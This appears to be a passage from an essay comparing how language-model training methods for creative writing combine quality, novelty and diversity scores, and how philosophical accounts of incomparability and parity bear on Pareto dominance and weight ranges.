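QDAIF never compares stories in different niches, but other methods for creative writing combine several scores at some stage. Most measure quality, novelty and diversity. Novelty is how much a text differs from a reference set, often a language model's ordinary answers to the same prompt. Diversity is how much the texts in a group differ from one another. Developers may add these scores, multiply them or set a minimum for one, and the choice can change which story ranks highest.

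### Weighted sums in CrPO and RISE-RL

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, modify DPO. Their method, CrPO, multiplies the loss for each pair of chosen and rejected texts by

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality,

where all four scores belong to the chosen text and the developer sets the λ's. Each score runs from 0 to 1. Diversity is the text's average distance in meaning from the other chosen texts for that prompt. Surprise is high when a separate language model predicts the text badly, and quality comes from a reward model. Novelty measures how far apart in meaning the text's words are, compared with the chosen texts as a whole. The formula takes the absolute difference, so a text with unusually similar words can count as just as novel as one with unusually varied words.

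This sum determines how much a pair counts in training, but not which text wins. Suppose all four weights are 1, and the chosen texts in two pairs have scores that add up to 3.0 and 1.5. The first pair counts twice as much as the second, but the model learns to prefer the chosen text in both.

The MuCE dataset holds more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, with each response rated by at least two people. Ismayilzada and colleagues combined each response's ratings into a single creativity score from 10 to 50 and chose the response with the higher score as the winner. They trained only on responses whose raters fully agreed, and acknowledge that this may hide genuine disagreement.

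In automatic tests, adding novelty, diversity or surprise alone produced the highest score on that measure. Adding quality as well raised quality but reduced the gain on the other measure. For most of the signals, a weight of 0.5 gave better results than larger weights.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later compared a CrPO version of Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary chat version on story writing. CrPO's stories had more varied plots, but they averaged 3.09 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.99 for the chat model, and were also less coherent. However, a reward model trained on human judgments of writing scored CrPO higher, at 6.09 out of 10 against 5.93. Quality therefore also combines several scores, and neither model dominates the other on all of them.

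*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader marks as met or missed. Ordinary rubric training uses the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. If two criteria have equal weight, a draft that meets only the first gets the same reward, 0.5, as a draft that meets only the second.

RISE-RL keeps this reward but also uses the separate marks to decide what the model should practice:

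1. The model writes a group of drafts, and the grader marks every criterion.
2. RISE-RL multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of drafts that missed it. If seven of eight drafts miss "original imagery", which has a weight of 3, its priority is 21. If two miss "consistent point of view", with a weight of 5, its priority is 10.
3. It adds the criteria with the highest priority to the prompt, and the model writes a second group.
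4. It keeps the drafts in the second group that score above the first group's average on the full rubric, and trains the model to write such drafts without the hints.

The hints stop once they no longer help much. The vector guides the model's attempts, while the weighted sum still determines which attempts to keep. On CreativeWriting-V3, a writing benchmark, RISE-RL raised the score of Qwen3-14B from 64.94 to 70.96 and that of Qwen3-4B from 40.28 to 46.73. Hou and colleagues also report a 5.8% gain in the diversity of creative writing. They report that the larger model scored 6.0 points higher with RISE-RL than with ordinary rubric training. This is almost exactly its gain over the starting model, so ordinary rubric training would have hardly changed the score.

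### A penalty for breaking the brief

A user may ask for an advertising slogan of no more than 15 words. If a slogan that obeys the limit scores 8.9 for writing and one that breaks it scores 9.0, training on writing quality favors the one the user can't use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, address this by subtracting a penalty from every text that breaks a requirement. They describe it as a weight that adjusts to each group. The smallest penalty that works is

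δ = [n × (r_max + γ) − total of all n scores] / (n − k),

where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a requirement, r_max is the highest score among those k texts, and γ is how far below the group's average they must end up.

Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2, only the 8 breaks a requirement, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4, so the 8 becomes 4. This is below the new average of 5, so GRPO makes the text less likely. If the weakest text had scored 8, the penalty would have been 1. The penalty for breaking the same requirement therefore depends on the rest of the group. RLMR also does not give requirements absolute priority, because in the first case the penalized text, now at 4, still ranks above the text at 2 that meets the requirement.

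The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. Language models judged the writing on WritingBench and WriteEval, while IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Reward | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
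| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

The filter discards a group if its texts all score very high, all score very low, or all break a requirement. If the equal-average model was trained without this filter, the filter accounts for most of RLMR's lead on WritingBench, and the penalty accounts for most of its lead on IFEval.

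Dominance does not rank the two slogans, since one is better written and the other obeys the limit. But hardly anyone would call them incomparable, because the user said that the limit matters. Stories A and B could both satisfy every requirement, in which case RLMR would rank them by its scalar score for writing quality.

### A sum and a product that disagree

Suppose two new stories, F and G, have scores from 0 to 1 for quality and novelty:

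| Story | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The sum ranks F first, because its high quality makes up for its low novelty. The product ranks G first, because multiplying by 0.2 removes most of the benefit of F's high quality. A developer who thinks creative work has to be both good and new might prefer the product.

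Multiplying the quality and novelty scores still involves a choice of weights. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a plain product gives quality and novelty equal weight on a logarithmic scale, and halving either score halves the product.

A developer who adds the scores also has to choose the unit of novelty, because rescaling it can change the winner. If we double both novelty scores, F's sum becomes 1.3 and G's becomes 1.5, so G now wins on the sum, and it still wins on the product. A developer who multiplies the scores has to choose the zero point of novelty, because shifting it can also change the winner. If we instead add 0.5 to both original novelty scores, F's product becomes 0.63 and G's becomes 0.50, so F now wins on the product, and it still wins on the sum.

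A zero point is hard to justify for quality scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model, because only the differences between those scores matter. Adding the same number to every score preserves the differences, but it can change which story ranks higher when quality is multiplied by another score, such as novelty.

### Quality times diversity

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies the two. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, describe its formula for a group of G texts. A classifier sorts the texts into sets with the same meaning, and each text gets

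reward = quality × (G − size of its set) / (G − 1).

If six of eight stories share one idea and two share another, the diversity factor is 0.29 for each of the six and 0.86 for each of the two. If all eight share one idea, every reward is zero, however good the stories are. In this description, quality is the reward model's raw score, so the rewards depend on that score's arbitrary zero point. A text with a negative score would lose reward by being more unusual.

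Albalak and colleagues compare DARLING with a similar method, DGRPO, which measures diversity as a text's average distance in meaning from the other texts in its group. DGRPO first passes the raw quality score through a sigmoid. With their settings, a raw score of −5 becomes 0.50, −2 becomes 0.95 and 0 becomes 0.99. Above about −2, a higher quality score hardly raises the reward, so diversity determines which of the good-enough texts gets the higher reward.

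Their own method, Creative Priming, trains a model to write hints instead of stories. For each prompt, it writes eight short hints, called primers. A second model, which does not change, writes eight responses to each primer. The primer's reward is the product of six factors:

- the average over its responses of quality times deviation, where deviation is the distance from the model's usual answers
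- the diversity of its own responses
- the distance between its responses and those of other primers
- a language model's rating of the primer
- the distance between the primer and others for the same prompt
- the distance between the primer and those for different prompts.

GRPO then raises the probability of the better primers. Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding a successful story directly makes that story more likely to recur, which works against novelty. By rewarding primers instead, the model can learn a way of finding ideas without learning to repeat any one result.

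They tested all three methods with Qwen3-8B on 100 open-ended prompts, with 64 responses per prompt. The table shows the versions whose reward included deviation. Quality, diversity and deviation are out of 100. The fourth column counts responses that pass a minimum for both quality and deviation and differ in meaning from one another.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Deviation | Good, novel and distinct | Share of front |
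|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 34.0 | 25.6 | 7.6 | 32.2% |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 16.4 | 22.5% |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 45.3% |

No method dominates another on the three averages. Creative Priming ranks second on each but produces the most responses that are both good and novel.

The last column shows each method's share of the Pareto front for quality and deviation, which Albalak and colleagues found by pooling the methods' responses to each prompt. None of the methods uses this front in training. Among versions trained without deviation, Creative Priming contributed 72.6% of the front, DGRPO 19.1% and DARLING 8.1%.

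A large share of the Pareto front does not guarantee good writing. Barring a tie, the response with the highest deviation is always on the front, even if it is nonsense. The count of good, novel and distinct responses is better evidence because it excludes nonsense, though it still relies on a language model to judge quality. Some of the prompts are also not literary, including one for a strong four-character password.

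Creative Priming used 64 responses per prompt in training and DGRPO used 8, so Albalak and colleagues also trained DGRPO with groups of up to 64 to make the comparison fairer. DGRPO did best with groups of 32 but still scored lower than Creative Priming on every measure that combined quality, deviation and variety. The primer also worked with models that were not used in its training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and the quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3.

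### A threshold and a search for difference

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define all three scores over everything a model might write in answer to a prompt:

- quality = the average usefulness of a response
- diversity = the average distance between two independent responses
- novelty = the average distance from a response to the nearest reference response.

Chen and colleagues call this a multi-objective problem, but their method, SEPO, does not keep a Pareto front. It builds a set of ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that shape how a model answers. In each round, a language model proposes new prompts, and SEPO rejects those whose estimated quality is below a threshold. It then measures how much the model's behavior under each remaining prompt differs from its behavior under the default instruction and under each prompt already selected. SEPO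 adds the prompt whose smallest difference is largest.

Suppose the threshold is 3, one candidate has a quality of 4.6 and a distance of 0.30, and another has a quality of 3.1 and a distance of 0.35. Neither dominates, so a Pareto front would keep both. SEPO adds the second because its distance is greater and quality above the threshold doesn't count. The first stays available for later rounds. After ten rounds the set is complete, and SEPO draws one of the ten at random for each response, without comparing finished stories.

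Chen and colleagues tried SEPO on four datasets with three small models, without changing the models' parameters. The scores below are a language model judge's average ratings out of 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Ten prompts without optimization | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Several answers in one output, with probabilities | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
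| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

SEPO neither dominates any other row nor is dominated by one. To pick a winner, Chen and colleagues rescale the three scores and take their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any score is low. This formula would put story G ahead of F, by 0.50 to 0.33. It ranks SEPO first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A sum could favor a method that is excellent on one measure and poor on another, so SEPO's first place depends partly on the formula.

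A more diverse set of stories does not necessarily give a reader a better single story. On one dataset, SEPO scored 1.08 points higher on diversity when it revised its prompts over several steps than when it selected from unrevised prompts. But with Qwen3-1.7B, 48.1% of responses were both good and novel with revision, compared with 51.5% without it.

### When originality costs usefulness

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from human ratings on whether quality and novelty conflict or a model could easily have more of both. Its method uses no reward. It compares a model's internal activity on prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", finds the parameters that matter only for the creative prompts, and makes them larger.

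People then rated the models' suggestions for unusual uses of a brick, a paperclip or a fork. For the unmodified models' suggestions, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. If the ratings were normally distributed, a partial order based on each pair of ratings would leave 66% and 72% of pairs of suggestions unranked, compared with 50% if the ratings were independent.

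Independent rating errors would pull a correlation toward zero, so they alone can't have produced these negative values. Selection might have contributed, because chat models rarely suggest uses that are both dull and useless, and the absence of such answers can make originality and utility look more opposed than they are. The ratings also cover only one-line ideas for using objects, and stories aren't useful in the same practical sense.

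If the trade-off is real, the Pareto front holds many different outputs, and the choice of weights or formula largely determines which kind the model learns to write. Training only on pairs in which one output dominates the other also leaves fewer pairs to learn from. But two works can still be comparable when there is a trade-off between them. For example, someone who needs to hold a door open can easily rank the uses of a brick.

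CreativityNeuro raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, while utility fell. Schapiro and colleagues tested whether the method had also improved the trade-off by measuring the hypervolume that the ratings covered. The hypervolume grew by 15.2%, but an increase of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The evidence that the method traded utility for originality is stronger than the evidence that it pushed the Pareto front outward.

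### What human readers judged

Four of these papers report human judgments. One of them presents CreativeInstruct, a method by Sahu and colleagues that combines no scores. It fine-tunes a chat model on texts in which tags mark passages from a more varied model without chat training, so the chat model learns when to write more freely.

| Method | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrPO | 320 comparisons of completed sentences | The version with novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline; adding quality made it slightly worse |
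| RLMR | 200 writing tasks | It won 45.5% of comparisons with training on writing quality alone and 33.5% with the equal average |
| CreativityNeuro | Uses for objects and game-show challenges, with 720 raters | More original and surprising, but the uses were less useful |
| CreativeInstruct | Stories compared with those of ordinary chat models | People found its stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons |

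The CrPO test used only four prompts, and people judged creativity without rating quality separately. That may help explain why the quality signal did not help. RLMR's judges could declare a tie, so it can come out ahead with a win rate below 50%. Its abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither result in the table. The figure equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would make sense as a score only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

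Albalak and colleagues relied on language model judges and automatic measures of distance. Chen and colleagues did the same and called for human studies of how readers perceive novelty and diversity.

### Different stories and unranked stories

Rewarding diversity can keep both A and B in a model's output by favoring whichever story is rarer. Suppose each story's quality is its equally weighted total, 6.5, and DARLING scores a group of three copies of A and one of B. Each copy of A gets 6.5 × 1/3, or about 2.2, and B gets 6.5, so training shifts the model toward B. In a group of three copies of B and one of A, training shifts it toward A. A method that left the pair unranked would not shift the model toward either story in either group.

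A weak story can benefit in the same way. If the group contains three copies of A and one of D, D gets 4.5 and outranks A, even though A dominates it. If we ignore the KL penalty and GRPO's rescaling, training a model that can write only these two stories balances out at 59% A and 41% D. Quality still has an effect, since two equally good stories would each make up half the output, but the model keeps writing the dominated story.

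The degree of difference between two stories is also a poor guide to whether a reader can rank them. A reader can easily rank a masterpiece above a failure in another genre, but may find it hard to compare two ghost stories with the same plot.

A quality threshold comes closer to leaving good works unranked, because every work above it counts as acceptable. But it fails part of the small-improvement test. If A and A+ both pass, the threshold doesn't rank A+ above A, and a search for difference may select A because its wording is slightly more unusual.

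None of these methods trains on a partial order. CrPO's data could supply one if the same people had rated both responses in a pair. A developer could then keep responses that raters disagreed on, and rank one response above another only when at least one rater preferred it and none preferred the other.

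## Whether Pareto dominance matches incomparability between works

A developer who ranks one response above another only when at least one rater preferred it and none preferred the other is using Pareto dominance, with raters as the components. If the components are voice and plot, the same requirement of agreement applies to criteria. But one story can be better than another on one criterion and worse on the other without the two being hard to compare, so conflicting scores may not make stories incomparable. The five requirements for a scoring method help to show where conflicting scores differ from incomparability.

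### Incomplete rankings as agreement among complete ones

Every partial order consists of the comparisons shared by some set of complete rankings. For the four stories, two rankings are enough: B, A, C, D and C, A, D, B. A and C are above D in both, and the order of every other pair is reversed. A critic who leaves some pairs unranked can therefore always be described as a committee that ranks one work above another only when every member's complete ranking does.

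Economists have proved related results for preferences over lotteries, such as a 30% chance of receiving story A and a 70% chance of receiving B. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) traces this work to Robert Aumann, who in 1962 used a single utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected value and ties any two lotteries between which the person is indifferent. Maximizing this function always leads to an option that no other option beats, but its values don't show which pairs the person left unranked. For example, the average of voice and plot puts A above both C and D, but the averages don't show that A dominates only D.

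Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single function with a set U. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. The theorem keeps the standard axioms of expected utility but doesn't require every pair to be ranked or tied. The most demanding of these axioms is independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change how they compare. Evren points out that finding the best options then amounts to finding a Pareto front with one component per utility function.

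If voice and plot were the two utilities, a coin flip between A and B would be better than receiving C for certain, because an equal mix of A and B has higher average scores than C. Someone who only wants to rank finished stories need not accept that. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) prove results that do not rely on lotteries. They call the required conditions surprisingly weak, except when the set of functions has to be finite. A reward vector has finitely many components, but this restriction is not a problem for comparing a group of outputs, because the group is also finite and a finite set of rankings can always represent a partial order on it.

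These results show that some set of complete rankings fits the critic's judgments, but not that the set consists of the voice ranking and the plot ranking.

Dominance on voice and plot passes the small-improvement test, because A+, which scores 9.2 on voice and 4.2 on plot, dominates A but not B. Two copies of A, by contrast, have equal vectors, so improving one puts it above the other. Dominance has more trouble with large improvements. If A's plot score rose from 4 to 8.9, the revised story would be five points ahead of B on voice and only 0.1 behind on plot, but dominance still wouldn't rank it above B.

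### Easy choices and equally good options

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options, a limitation he calls the Identification Problem. An agent that reduces its objectives to one number rules out incomparability. An agent that looks for the Pareto front does not, but Wang thinks it still can't tell which options are incomparable.

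Wang's example of a sensible use of the front comes from organ allocation. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers and recorded outcomes such as deaths and regional inequality. They identified the policies that no other policy dominated and left the choice among them to policymakers. Wang's objection to the front is that two options can both be on it for very different reasons.

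Two options can fail to dominate each other because each is better in some respect, even if the choice between them is easy. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody would find that choice hard, but neither option dominates if having cake is one of the objectives.

Two options that Pareto dominance leaves unranked may be equally good rather than incomparable. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between them, while another finds them incomparable. If we add an apple to the first bundle, the indifferent shopper must now prefer it, but the other shopper need not. Dominance leaves the bundles unranked for both shoppers, before and after the change.

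This makes passing the small-improvement test less impressive. Suppose a critic considers one point of voice worth exactly one point of plot. For this critic, A and B are equally good, and A+ is better than B. Dominance still leaves A+ and B unranked, so they count as incomparable even though the critic prefers A+.

A model may be equally likely to choose either of two options because they are equally good, because it lacks information, or because they are incomparable. Wang therefore rejects entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, as a test of hard choices.

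He thinks the problem affects efforts to make AI agents follow human values. Experts might all be certain that no exact weighting of fairness against efficiency is correct, and an agent that needed one could not follow them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. An agent that learns from people's past choices may also mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference.

### A jury of weightings

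Wang bases his proposed solution on Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). They start with a set of permissible preference orderings, each of which comes from an acceptable way of weighing the criteria. One item is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two items are equally good if every ordering ties them. If the orderings disagree, the items are incommensurable, which this reference calls incomparable. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the orderings to jurors, who may all be in one person's mind.

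Wang suggests giving an AI agent such a jury, made up of several scalar reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would rank two options only if the models agreed unanimously. Suppose it has two models, at the ends of the range used to illustrate the vagueness view:

| Story | Voice weight 0.45 | Voice weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| A+ | 6.45 | 6.95 |
| B | 6.75 | 6.25 |

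As before, A+ ranks above A but is unranked against B. A single model with equal weights can represent the critic who trades voice and plot one for one. It ties A with B and ranks A+ above B. Different juries can therefore represent the two kinds of critic that dominance does not distinguish.

With two different weightings, the jury never finds two stories equally good if their voice and plot scores differ, because no such pair ties under both weightings. This may be the right result. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) notes that Chang has argued that very different items are normally not equally good.

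The jury's unanimity rule is a form of Pareto dominance. With the two models' totals as components, A's vector is (6.25, 6.75) and B's is (6.75, 6.25), so neither dominates. Wang's objection therefore applies to using the raw criteria as components, but not to dominance in general.

Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. But if the jurors use the same voice and plot scores and differ only in their weights, the extra computation is negligible. A story's total score varies linearly with the weight, so checking both ends of a range covers every weighting in between. Separately trained reward models would need more computation, and they might disagree because of training errors rather than because several weightings are acceptable.

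Wang contrasts his proposal with robust optimization, which assumes that one correct weighting exists but is unknown. For his jury, he assumes that no single weighting is correct. Both approaches could use the same calculation, so the jury's disagreement does not show which assumption is true. Wang treats recognizing a hard choice as a separate problem from how an agent should then settle it.

### The lopsided pair

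Suppose a new story, H, scores 1 for voice and 9.1 for plot, while B scores 4 and 9. Most readers would prefer B, but Pareto dominance leaves the pair unranked because H leads by 0.1 on plot. Dominance therefore fails the requirement to rank lopsided pairs.

One work dominates another only if it wins under every weighting strictly between 0 and 1, including one that puts only 1% of the weight on voice. H wins at that weighting, but B wins whenever voice gets more than about 3.2%. Few critics would accept a lower weight on voice when judging a story.

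A developer could fix this by counting only weightings that give voice a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. B then scores 7.5 at one end of that range and 5.5 at the other, while H scores 6.7 and 3.4, so B ranks above H. A+ scores 5.7 and 7.7, so A+ and B are still unranked, and this version also passes the small-improvement test.

With these limits, a story ranks above another if its lead on one criterion is more than about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) times its deficit on the other. B ranks above H because it leads by 3 points and trails by only 0.1. A+ leads B by 5.2 points and trails by 4.8, so neither ranks above the other. The version of A with a plot score of 8.9 now ranks above B too.

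The table shows which story ranks higher under each rule. The last row assumes that voice and plot scores are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out.

| Pair | Dominance | Voice weight 0.3–0.7 | Voice weight 0.45–0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and B | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| B and H | Unranked | B | B |
| B and D | Unranked | B | B |
| C and H | Unranked | Unranked | C |
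| A and C | Unranked | Unranked | A |
| Random pairs left unranked | 50% | 24% | 6% |

The wider range does not rank C above H, because at a voice weight of 0.3 H's plot makes up for its terrible voice. The narrower range does rank C above H, but it also ranks A above C, which some critics would dispute. To rank C above H and leave A and C unranked against each other, the lower limit on the voice weight must be between about 0.38 and 0.40.

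Adding up the scores may be the real problem here. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, point out that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts, as when a machine is worthless because one part is missing. A voice score of 1 might ruin a story in the same way. Instead of using a weighted sum, a juror could judge each story by its lower score, which would put C first and H last. If every juror penalized a very low score heavily enough, C would rank above H without such finely tuned limits.

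### Where the limits come from

Hájek and Rabinowicz assume that some weightings are admissible but don't provide a way to find them. A developer could infer the range of admissible weights from a critic's verdicts, using rankings to narrow the range and unranked pairs to determine what it must include. If the critic ranks B above H, the range must start above 0.032, and if the critic ranks B above D, it must end below 0.83. If the critic leaves C unranked against both A and B, the range must include weights below 0.4 and above 0.6.

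The method works only if the critic refuses because the works are incomparable, not out of doubt or indifference. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably make this distinction, and worries that a small group of experts would not be representative.

Sharp limits also seem arbitrary. Suppose A's author keeps improving the plot while the voice score stays at 9. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, a draft that scores 6.8 for plot is unranked against B, but one that scores 6.9 is better than B. Broome objected to incomparability partly because it seemed to need a sharp border like this one.

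Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that incommensurability comes in degrees. They suggest that Einstein and Bach are incommensurable in genius, that it is a little easier to favor Einstein over Chopin, and easier still to favor him over Schumann. He was clearly a greater genius than Salieri, the mediocre composer in *Amadeus*. Their simplest measure is the share of permissible orderings that favor one item. For the improving drafts of A, with all weights between 0.3 and 0.7 counted equally, the shares are:

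| A's plot score | Weightings that prefer A to B |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 81% |
| 6.8 | 99% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

On this view, the border is the last small step in a gradual change. Hájek and Rabinowicz call the first item "almost better" than the second when its share is just below 100%. The shares still depend on the limits. For example, a range from 0.25 to 0.75 would give the draft with a plot score of 6 a share of 75%.

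A developer can't safely treat "almost better" as "better", because it isn't transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three orderings, listed from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, but all three put 1 above 4. If two-thirds counts as "almost all", then each step from 1 to 4 is an improvement on almost all the orderings, yet the last option is worse than the first on every ordering. With more options, the same thing can happen even when the required share is close to 100%.

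This reversal cannot happen with two criteria and a single range of weights. The weightings that rank one story above another always lie at one end of the range, so any majority includes the middle weighting, which ranks all the stories consistently. With three or more criteria, a chain of majority preferences can lead to a worse story.

Hájek and Rabinowicz developed degrees to avoid a paradox in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the paradox only by accepting serious drawbacks. This criticism does not directly affect the ranking of stories.

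The limits are still somewhat arbitrary, but the most obvious verdicts don't depend on their exact values. For example, B ranks above H whether the lower limit is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A single weighting is more arbitrary, because it ranks or ties every pair that a range would leave open.

### Splitting or adding criteria

A dominates D because both score 4 for plot and A scores higher for voice. Suppose the panel replaces plot with separate scores for structure and ending. A gets 3 for structure and 5 for ending, and D gets 5 and 3. Each pair of scores still averages 4, but D now leads on structure, so neither story dominates the other, even though the stories haven't changed.

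Although dominance depends on how finely the criteria divide a work, it does not change when a developer includes the same criterion twice. Repetition can change an equally weighted average; for example, counting plot twice lowers A's average to 5.7 and raises B's to 7.3.

Limits on the weights can also undo the effect of splitting plot. Suppose voice gets between 30% and 70% of the total weight, and structure gets between 30% and 70% of the rest. A then ranks above D at every permitted weighting, by at least 0.64. The developer still has to decide that structure and ending belong together as parts of plot.

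Limits on the weights stop a trivial advantage from protecting H, but they could also stop a major achievement from protecting a work that succeeds in an unexpected way. Story E is told through the index of an imaginary book, and C dominates it unless form is scored as a component. With form included, E leads C by four points on form and trails by one on both voice and plot, so under a weighted sum it beats C only if form gets more than 20% of the weight. If a developer capped form at 15%, C would rank above E at every permitted weighting.

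### Errors that look like conflict

Limits on the weights also change how often measurement error leaves a pair unranked. Suppose A+ is truly 0.2 points better than A on both criteria, and a judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The table shows how often each rule would produce each result.

| Rule | A+ above A | Unranked | A above A+ |
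|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Voice weight 0.3–0.7 | 53% | 23% | 24% |

Limiting the weights leaves fewer pairs unranked but produces more wrong rankings. Leaving pairs unranked can therefore be useful when scores are unreliable, even if the works are comparable, but an unranked pair isn't evidence that the works are incomparable.

Averaging 16 independent scorings would let dominance rank A+ above A 76% of the time and A above A+ 2% of the time, and leave them unranked the other 22%. But averaging won't remove errors that a judge repeats every time, such as the halo effect.

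### Parity without a conflict between scores

Chang holds that two things on a par still differ in value by some amount, while two strictly incomparable things have no difference in value at all, not even a difference of zero. Parity is symmetric, isn't transitive, and never holds between a thing and itself. Being unranked under Pareto dominance has the same three features, but strict incomparability could have them too, so we can't tell from an unranked pair whether the two works are on a par or strictly incomparable.

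Rabinowicz separates parity from incomparability by asking which preferences are permissible. If two works are on a par, it is permissible to prefer either one. To make room for incomparability, he also allows people to have no preference at all, which differs from indifference. Weighted jurors can represent parity on this account, but not incomparability, because each juror always ranks or ties the two works. *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz, 2012) bases the model on permissible degrees of favoring each item separately, to answer objections to the earlier version.

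Rabinowicz reports that Chang rejects the idea that permissible preferences can explain comparisons of value. If Chang is right, disagreement among jurors may accompany parity without constituting it.

Two works might be on a par even when their scores don't conflict. Suppose a farce and an elegy both score 8 for voice and 8 for plot, one through comic timing and the other through restraint. Under Pareto dominance, or any set of weightings, they would count as equally good, and a slightly improved farce would rank above the elegy. A critic could reasonably disagree. Splitting voice into comic timing and restraint would leave these two works unranked, but however finely the scores are divided, two works can earn the same scores in different ways. Readers' overall judgments offer a better solution, because some readers may prefer the farce and others the elegy.

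Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that parity would require a new kind of training data. Because parity is not transitive, they think a dataset would have to record it as a feature of pairs, much as it would record who loves whom. They also worry that a partial order could hide the difference between works that are equally good and works that are on a par. A formal preference relation can distinguish these cases. In Evren's definitions, a person is indifferent between two options if each is at least as good as the other, and the options are incomparable if neither is.

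The stories also show that a developer doesn't have to record a non-transitive relation pair by pair. The panel scored A, A+ and B separately, and those scores and a range of weights are enough to rank A+ above A while leaving both unranked against B. But to set the range, a developer would need to know which pairs critics decline to rank and why. Laitinen and Sahlgren are therefore right that developers would need new data about pairs, though not a label for every pair.

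## How one output is chosen from an unranked set

Even after critics have supplied every judgment a developer could want, a model can still leave stories A, B and C unranked against one another. A user who asks for a ghost story wants only one, so the system has to choose among the three. If it chooses by a scale that puts one of them on top, keeping the scores separate has only delayed the ranking.

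### The deferral objection

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this charge against multi-objective methods in general. Spizzirri accepts that a Pareto front can hold conflicting values without weighing them, and calls this a real improvement on a single number. The difficulty comes when the system has to act, because it can then choose in only three ways:

- It can apply weights, perhaps ones that nobody has stated, which puts the options back on a single scale.
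- It can pick arbitrarily, in which case it can no longer claim to act on human values.
- It can ask a person each time, which takes too much effort when there are many decisions. The answers also reveal less than they seem to. A person who picks A may have a deep conviction, a passing whim or a wrong idea of what B contains, and the record looks the same.

Multi-objective methods, Spizzirri concludes, "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

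A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to escape this argument, because any procedure for choosing a story must use some reason for preferring it, choose without one, or leave the choice to somebody else. The drawbacks of these options are easier to dispute, especially those of an arbitrary pick. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against safety, where most people would find a coin flip alarming. A coin flip between stories A and B is less worrying, and it is only partly arbitrary, because the scores have already ruled out D, which other stories dominate.

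### Scalarizing later by design

Many researchers who work with vector rewards would accept the description but deny that it is a criticism. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) supports the utility-based approach, which assumes that each user has a utility function that turns a vector of results into one number. Developers use whatever they know about that function to decide which solutions are worth learning. The older axiomatic approach takes the whole Pareto front as the answer.

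*MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmarks for systems with several learning agents, gives two examples of useful knowledge about the user's utility. If the utility function is linear, the set of solutions can be smaller, and if the user sets a minimum for one component, the system can spend less time on results below that minimum. In the story example, a linear utility function would rule out C, and a minimum of 5 for plot would rule out A. When the developer knows nothing about the user's utility, the utility-based approach uses the full front.

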